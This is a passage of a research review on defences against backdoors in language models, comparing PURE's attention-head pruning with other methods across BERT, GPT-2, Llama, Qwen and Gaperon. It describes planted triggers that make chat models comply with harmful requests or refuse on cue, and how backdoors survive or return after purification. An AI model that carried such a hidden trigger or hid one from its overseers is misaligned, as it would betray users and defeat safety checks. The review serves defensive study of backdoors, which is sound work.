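A head's relative importance is its effect on the loss, estimated from gradients, divided by the largest such effect. A head with a similarity of 0.99 and a relative importance of 0.5 scores about 0.16. Heads that score below 0.3 count as suspicious, and those above 0.7 count as safe. The method trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention of the safe heads, then fine-tunes the model with a learning rate 40 times as high for safe heads as for suspicious ones. On BERT with HiddenKiller and SST-2, alignment alone reduced the ASR to 14.96% but also lowered clean accuracy to 81.06%. Fine-tuning alone kept clean accuracy at 90.19% but left an ASR of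 67.34%. Together, they gave an ASR of 15.66% and clean accuracy of 90.03%.

This defence can use a triggered text that nobody has labelled as one, whereas PURE has to clean the model before any triggered text arrives. In the deployment that Jin and colleagues describe, the defence starts when an incoming text makes the heads unusually similar, and it uses that text to find the suspicious heads.

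### Conflicting results for PURE and MEFT

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, found the opposite ranking. In their tests with SST-2 and IMDB reviews on BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, PURE had a lower ASR than MEFT in all 24 settings. All their main attacks use word-level triggers, including LWS, which learns which words to substitute and is unrelated to LWP.

All three groups tested BadNets on BERT with SST-2 as both the attacker's and the user's data. Their results for PURE were roughly similar, with the attack's success rate falling to 14.63% in the original paper, 16.98% in Jin and colleagues' tests and 29.2% in Das and colleagues'. The results for MEFT varied much more, at 86.36%, 15.23% and 99.8% respectively. The groups poisoned different shares of the training data (50%, 20% and 10%), but MEFT's results don't consistently rise or fall with that share, so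 the cause of the variation remains unclear.

PURE's other results varied more. On DistilBERT with SST-2, Das and colleagues found that a version of RIPPLe still succeeded on 98.5% of triggered texts after PURE, while the original paper reports 12.39%. Their version trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, and its target class was "negative" instead of "positive". For BadNets on RoBERTa with news topics, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 99.2% after PURE. On BERT with three-word triggers, PURE reduced the ASR to 2.5% for "the silver quill" but only to 85.0% for "a crimson echo". Plain fine-tuning had already cut the ASR for "the silver quill" to 4.0%.

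Das and colleagues propose a defence that does not change the model's weights. Their method scores each token by how far the attention it receives exceeds the average, multiplied by how strongly the output depends on its embedding. If the highest score in a text is unusual compared with clean texts, the method misspells the token with that score before classification. In their main tests on BERT with film reviews, this reduced the ASR to 0% for all three attacks and took under a minute, compared with about 27 minutes for PURE. In further tests on BERT, with other attacks and with triggers of several words, the ASR stayed below 6%. However, the method relies on the trigger standing out as a token. *Patronus* (2025), which does not test PURE, found that the method left an ASR of 89.57% on SST-2 for an attack that ties the trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a label.

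### Models that generate text

The latest of these tests departs further from PURE's original purpose. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied five chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Averaged over models and attacks, the ASR was 65.18% without a defence, 31.83% with PURE, 29.86% with a pruning method designed to make models faster, and 22.61% with ordinary fine-tuning on safety data.

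PURE's results varied widely between models. It lowered the ASR from 82.36% to 20.90% on Llama 2, but only from 81.08% to 58.89% on Llama 3.1. Li, Han and colleagues say they rebuilt the training data from a set of harmful requests and otherwise kept PURE's default settings. They don't give the main details of this adaptation, including what replaces [CLS] and how an accuracy threshold applies to free text.

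Their own method first searches for strings that act like triggers, then finds the neurons that respond to them differently. It weakens about 0.1% of the model's neurons, all in the feed-forward layers, and leaves the attention heads unchanged. The average ASR fell to 2.52% for the original triggers. This result is a reason to doubt that attention heads are the only place to stop a backdoor.

### Attackers who adapt, and backdoors that return

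Zhao and colleagues tested PURE only against attacks that predate it, so the results can't show how it would perform against an attack designed to get around its pruning of low-variance heads and its penalty on concentrated attention.

A low LFR also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone from the weights. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used several purification methods to bring the ASR of backdoored image classifiers to very low levels, then briefly retrained the purified models on a small dataset that included a few triggered images. The backdoors quickly returned. Clean models retrained the same way kept a low ASR, so the purified models must have retained something of the backdoor. Models that had learned the correct labels for images with the real trigger also resisted, which suggests that a defender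 who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor more thoroughly.

Min and colleagues did not test PURE or any language model. Their retraining test would be simple to apply to a purified BERT. It would involve fine-tuning that model and a clean BERT on the same few reviews containing "bb" and comparing how fast the LFR rises, but Zhao and colleagues did not do this. Their results show that the rare-word triggers lost most of their effect in most settings, but not whether PURE erased the association between "bb" and "positive" or only stopped it from affecting the output.

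## Interventions that test where a backdoor is located

A head that shifts its attention to the trigger "bb" may be part of the backdoor, or it may only be reacting to an unusual word. Attention measurements can't distinguish these cases, but an intervention can, because it changes the head while keeping the input the same. If disabling the head stops the model from predicting the attacker's label, the backdoor probably relied on that head.

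Interventions can support different claims about a head, which are easy to confuse:

- The head responds to the trigger. Comparing its attention with and without the trigger is enough to show this.
- The backdoor needs the head. To show this, a researcher has to disable the head and find that the backdoor stops while the model still works on ordinary text.
- The backdoor is stored only in the head. This would also require that no other part of the model has learned anything about the trigger.

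Disabling an attention head can stop a backdoor even if poisoning did not change that head. Suppose poisoning gives the trigger word "bb" a distinctive embedding, an ordinary head copies that signal to [CLS], and a feed-forward layer turns it into a "positive" prediction. Disabling any of these parts stops the backdoor, but the head may be identical to one in a clean model. Disabling a head can also fail to reveal that it is involved, because the backdoor will still work if a second head can carry the same signal.

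### Pruning the drifting heads in BERT

Lyu and colleagues knew the triggers in their backdoored BERT models, so they could prune the heads whose attention shifted to those triggers. The table shows how many percentage points this pruning added to the models' accuracy on triggered texts.

| Reviews | All drifting heads pruned | Only separator heads | Only non-semantic heads | Only semantic heads |
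|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 30.81 | 22.29 | 6.04 | 2.17 |
| SST-2 | 23.15 | 15.00 | 1.82 | 0.10 |
| Yelp | 32.02 | 21.60 | 6.95 | 2.13 |
| Amazon | 21.67 | 16.53 | 8.06 | 2.78 |

Before pruning, the attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered texts. On IMDB, pruning therefore raised accuracy on these texts from about 3% to 34%. On SST-2 and Amazon, the models still mislabeled more than three-quarters of them after pruning. Lyu and colleagues ran the experiment to confirm that drifting is the main cause of the misclassification, but the results show only that it contributes.

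Even that contribution is uncertain. A classifier damaged enough to choose between the two labels at random would get half of the triggered texts right, so general damage could account for some of the improvement. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen heads would have helped to rule this out, but Lyu and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their results are also averages over many models, so pruning may have removed the backdoor from some and barely affected others.

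Separator heads had the largest effect, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to their number. That seems to be only part of the reason, because separator heads also had the largest effect per head. The average IMDB model had about 14 drifting separator heads, and the gain was 1.6 points per separator head, compared with 0.9 per non-semantic head and 0.4 per semantic head.

Pruning had the most effect in the last three layers, which contain most of the drifting heads. Some of the remaining errors may come from heads that never attend to the trigger but pick up traces of it from other words.

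### Feed-forward layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that feed-forward layers mattered more to the backdoor than attention layers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a text-generating model with 355 million parameters, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. They then replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time with its average over texts without the trigger. This method, called mean ablation, removes a layer's response to the trigger but keeps its typical output.

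Before any ablation, the backdoor was already weak, with an ASR of 0.29, measured as the average toxicity probability that a separate classifier assigned to the model's output. Mean ablation of the feed-forward part of layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the attention part of any layer from 2 to 8 left it at 0.23 or higher. Ablating the feed-forward parts of layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12, so some of the backdoor still worked.

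Lamparth and Reuel also trained a three-layer toy model on strings of positive and negative words. Ablating any of its feed-forward layers removed the backdoor completely. Ablating the first attention layer did too, but it also made the output incoherent. They concluded that the backdoor requires attention heads, but that these can stay as they were in the clean model, which would mean the backdoor isn't stored in them.

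They then tested whether keeping one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium fixed during the poisoned fine-tuning made a backdoor harder to plant. The ASR reached only 0.12 to 0.14, whether they fixed layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. Mean ablation, however, had shown no significant effect for any layer after the eighth. A layer can evidently affect how well the model learns a backdoor even if it has little effect once the backdoor is in place.

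Another test is to build a backdoor in a clean model by changing only the suspected parts. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the feed-forward parts of layers 2 and 3 in an unpoisoned GPT-2 Medium with simple matrices designed to push triggered text towards toxicity. This produced an ASR of 0.03, or 0.06 when they also mixed the embedding of a swear word into those of the trigger words. These changes can therefore create a backdoor, but only a weak one.

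These results are compatible with the BERT experiment. Lyu and colleagues pruned heads in many layers at once, while Lamparth and Reuel ablated one attention layer at a time, and a backdoor that can use heads in several layers may survive the loss of any one layer. The tasks also differ, since a BERT classifier has to bring all its evidence to [CLS], whereas GPT-2 has to change the course of a whole passage. Lamparth and Reuel caution that their findings may not carry over to stronger backdoors or larger models.

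### Ranking heads in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose heads by their effect on the output instead of their attention patterns. They fine-tuned three kinds of backdoor into 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. A trigger sentence made the model label world news as sport, "Current year: 2024" made it refuse every request, and "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests.

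For each head, they recorded the average output on triggered prompts and inserted it into the model while it processed a clean prompt. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the attacker's output y:

Effect = P(y | clean prompt, head's output replaced)^(1/k) − P(y | clean prompt)^(1/k)

Here k is the number of tokens in y, and the exponent makes long and short outputs comparable. They averaged the score over many prompts, disabled the highest-scoring heads, and measured the ASR on triggered prompts.

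| Model and backdoor | No heads disabled | 1 head | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, news label | 100% | 98.39% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
| Llama 2, refusal | 100% | 100% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
| Llama 2, harmful requests | 75.78% | 60.94% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Qwen 2.5, news label | 91.94% | 90.32% | 59.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen 2.5, refusal | 100% | 100% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen 2.5, harmful requests | 78.91% | 75.00% | 66.80% | 54.30% |

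The paper's headline result is that disabling 32 heads, about 3% of the total, cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat this figure in the 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. But it holds for only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama 2. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen 2.5, the ASR fell by less than 10%, and disabling 32 heads worked less well than disabling 16.

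The refusal backdoor in Llama 2 shows that a head can promote a backdoor without being necessary for it. Inserting the output of one head in layer 30 raised the probability of the attacker's refusal by about 20 percentage points per token. Yet disabling the highest-scoring head left the attack success rate at 100%, so other parts of the model must have been able to produce the refusal without that head.

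Even the drop to 69.53% is misleading, because the ASR for this backdoor counts only the exact refusal that the attacker trained. If a model answers "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", the attack is counted as a failure. Llama 2 often rewords its refusals this way once the 32 heads are disabled, and it still refuses nearly all triggered prompts. The news-label backdoor is less prone to this miscounting because a news label is either right or wrong. Disabling heads can also make both models worse at answering ordinary prompts, which the ASR doesn't measure.

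Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a "backdoor vector". Subtracting it from the running representation at a single layer lowered the ASR for Qwen's news-label backdoor from 91.94% to 0%, while disabling the same heads had left it at 30.65%. For Qwen's refusal backdoor, subtraction lowered the ASR to 25%, though here too the measure may miss reworded refusals. Vectors built from random heads had little effect. Subtraction probably worked better than disabling heads because other heads or feed-forward layers add much the same signal to the running representation. Subtraction can cancel that signal whatever its source, while disabling a head removes only that head's share.

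Yu and colleagues needed triggered prompts to find the heads and build the vector, so a PURE user, who doesn't know the trigger, couldn't apply either method directly. Their results suggest that this user's task is hard, because head pruning left most of the backdoor working in three of the six cases even though they knew the trigger and had ranked the heads by their effect.

### Forcing a head to attend evenly

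PURE's second step trains heads to spread their attention rather than disabling them. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this idea in *Backdoor Collapse*. They multiplied a head's queries and keys by a number close to zero. This makes the scores for all tokens nearly equal, so the head divides its attention almost evenly. The head still passes on information, but it can no longer give the trigger extra attention.

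One experiment evened out the attention of one head at a time in a Qwen 2.5 model that adds "Aha" to its answers when the prompt contains "Current year 2024". In the layers that mattered most, changing a single head lowered the attack success rate by between 39.8% and 43.2%. This supports the assumption behind PURE's penalty that a backdoor can depend on selective attention, but more than half of the successful attacks still worked.

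Lin and colleagues found much larger drops, of 72.4% to 99.2%, after the first stage of their defence had changed the model. That stage plants two new triggers with a harmless response, and this tends to overwrite the response to the attacker's trigger too. The second stage trains the model to answer normally when it sees the new triggers. For one of the planted triggers, evening out one head's attention lowered the success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%. Only the range of 39.8% to 43.2% was measured on the attacker's backdoor before the defence changed the model.

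The result seems to conflict with that of Yu and colleagues, who saw no change in the ASR after disabling the highest-scoring head in the same kind of Qwen model with nearly the same trigger. But their backdoor produced a refusal instead of an "Aha", and they planted it by training a small set of added weights, while Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the full model. The interventions also differ, because disabling a head removes its contribution, whereas evening out its attention replaces it with a blend of all the preceding tokens. Later layers have never received such a blend from that head, so it may disrupt more than the backdoor.

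A further test by Lin and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. They used a model whose backdoor an attacker had planted through human-feedback training, in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. When they evened out the heads in layer 5 or 11 one at a time, the ASR fell by 97% on average over all the heads in the layer. Evening out almost any single head in those layers must therefore have been enough to stop the backdoor. It seems unlikely that each of these heads has a special role in the backdoor, so the test is better evidence about which layers matter than about which heads do.

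The layers that mattered also changed with further training. After Lin and colleagues planted their own triggers, evening out heads in layers 5 and 11 lowered the ASR by only about 20%, while doing so in layers 4, 6 and 7 lowered it by 85% to 96%. PURE chooses which heads to prune before its final fine-tuning. If that training also changes which parts of the model a backdoor relies on, the remaining heads could carry the backdoor in place of the pruned ones. But ordinary fine-tuning on clean reviews changes a model much less than planting new backdoors does, and nobody has tested whether it has this effect.

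PURE's penalty is also less direct than this intervention, because it works through training on clean text. Lin and colleagues show what can happen when a head's attention is even on a triggered text, but not that PURE's penalty makes attention even on such a text.

### A backdoor from pre-training

All the backdoors so far came from further training of an existing model. Three 2026 studies from Inria, the French national computing institute, examined backdoors that a model learned during its initial training. The Gaperon models generate English and French text, and their developers planted harmless triggers in them at this stage. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German.

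In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version. They ran the model once with the real trigger and once with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. They then copied the activity of one part from the real run into the noisy run and measured how much of the preference for French returned. For example, if French words score 5 points higher than English words with the trigger and 1 point lower with noise, the difference between the runs is 6 points. If copying one part raises the noisy result from −1 to 2.7, that part restores 3.7 of the 6 points, or about 62%.

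Researchers found that heads in the early layers move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position of the prompt. No single head restored more than about 3% of the backdoor's effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20% to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers trained to recognize French don't detect. In the last layer, the feed-forward network converts the signal into a preference for French words. This network restored about 62% of the effect by itself.

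The size of these effects depends partly on how a researcher removes the trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues used common English words instead of noise, the later measurements changed by at most about three percentage points. But the share of the effect they could restore at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, probably because noise disrupted the heads that normally read the trigger.

The trigger's signal travels through a single position in the text, so corrupting that position at any layer stops the model from switching to French. The corruption can also make the model produce nonsense, because that position also carries ordinary information.

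In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders to intervene more precisely. These networks break a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers found features in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running representation that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Disabling the attention and feed-forward features rarely stopped the switch to French or German, but disabling features of the running representation reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and of German ones from 92% to 0%.

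This is clear evidence that a part of the model can respond to a trigger without controlling the backdoor. Attention may still be important, because the running representation at layer 15 includes everything the heads in earlier layers have added. The most effective place to block a signal may be well after the parts that produced it.

Antoun and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on text without the trigger, as a user who didn't know the trigger would have to. At layer 15, the autoencoder itself then disrupted the language switch, so they couldn't test the effect of disabling individual features. At layer 26, they could lower the share of French continuations only from 75% to 39%. They still used the trigger to choose which features to disable, so a user who didn't know it should expect a worse result.

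### Heads that serve both the backdoor and the normal task

The Gaperon triggers appear to work partly through heads that the model already uses to choose a language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, ranked heads in two ways. They first compared prompts containing a real trigger with prompts containing similar but meaningless Latin, to find the heads that carry the trigger's effect. They then compared ordinary French or German passages with English ones, to find the heads that carry information about language. They measured the overlap between the two top-ten lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

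J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Across the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the Jaccard index J between the two lists of ten heads ranged from 0.18 (3 shared heads out of 17 different ones) to 0.43 (6 out of 14). Randomly chosen lists would have an average index below 0.01.

Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German passages. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that extensive training on French gave these models other routes to the same output. If so, the shared heads carry the French trigger's signal, but the backdoor can work without them.

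The most prominent shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found that the French signal passes through most of the later layers without a clear contribution from individual parts. These findings may not conflict, because the two studies used different methods on the same trigger and model. Lasnier and colleagues compared the trigger with other Latin words instead of noise, inserted each head's average output instead of its output on the same prompt, and measured the probability of one particular next word instead of a general preference for French.

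Heads that both the task and the backdoor use are a problem for any defence that relies on pruning. PURE's accuracy threshold tends to protect these heads because the task needs them. Pruning them anyway would damage the model, and the French results suggest that it might not stop the backdoor.

A language switch is a special case, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing heads in the same way. Head 11 in Zhao and colleagues' pilot, whose attention moved from "bad" to "bb", may serve both the original task and the backdoor. Pruning that head could reduce the model's ability to recognize a bad review, while the penalty on concentrated attention would have to weaken the head's response to "bb" without removing its attention to "bad".
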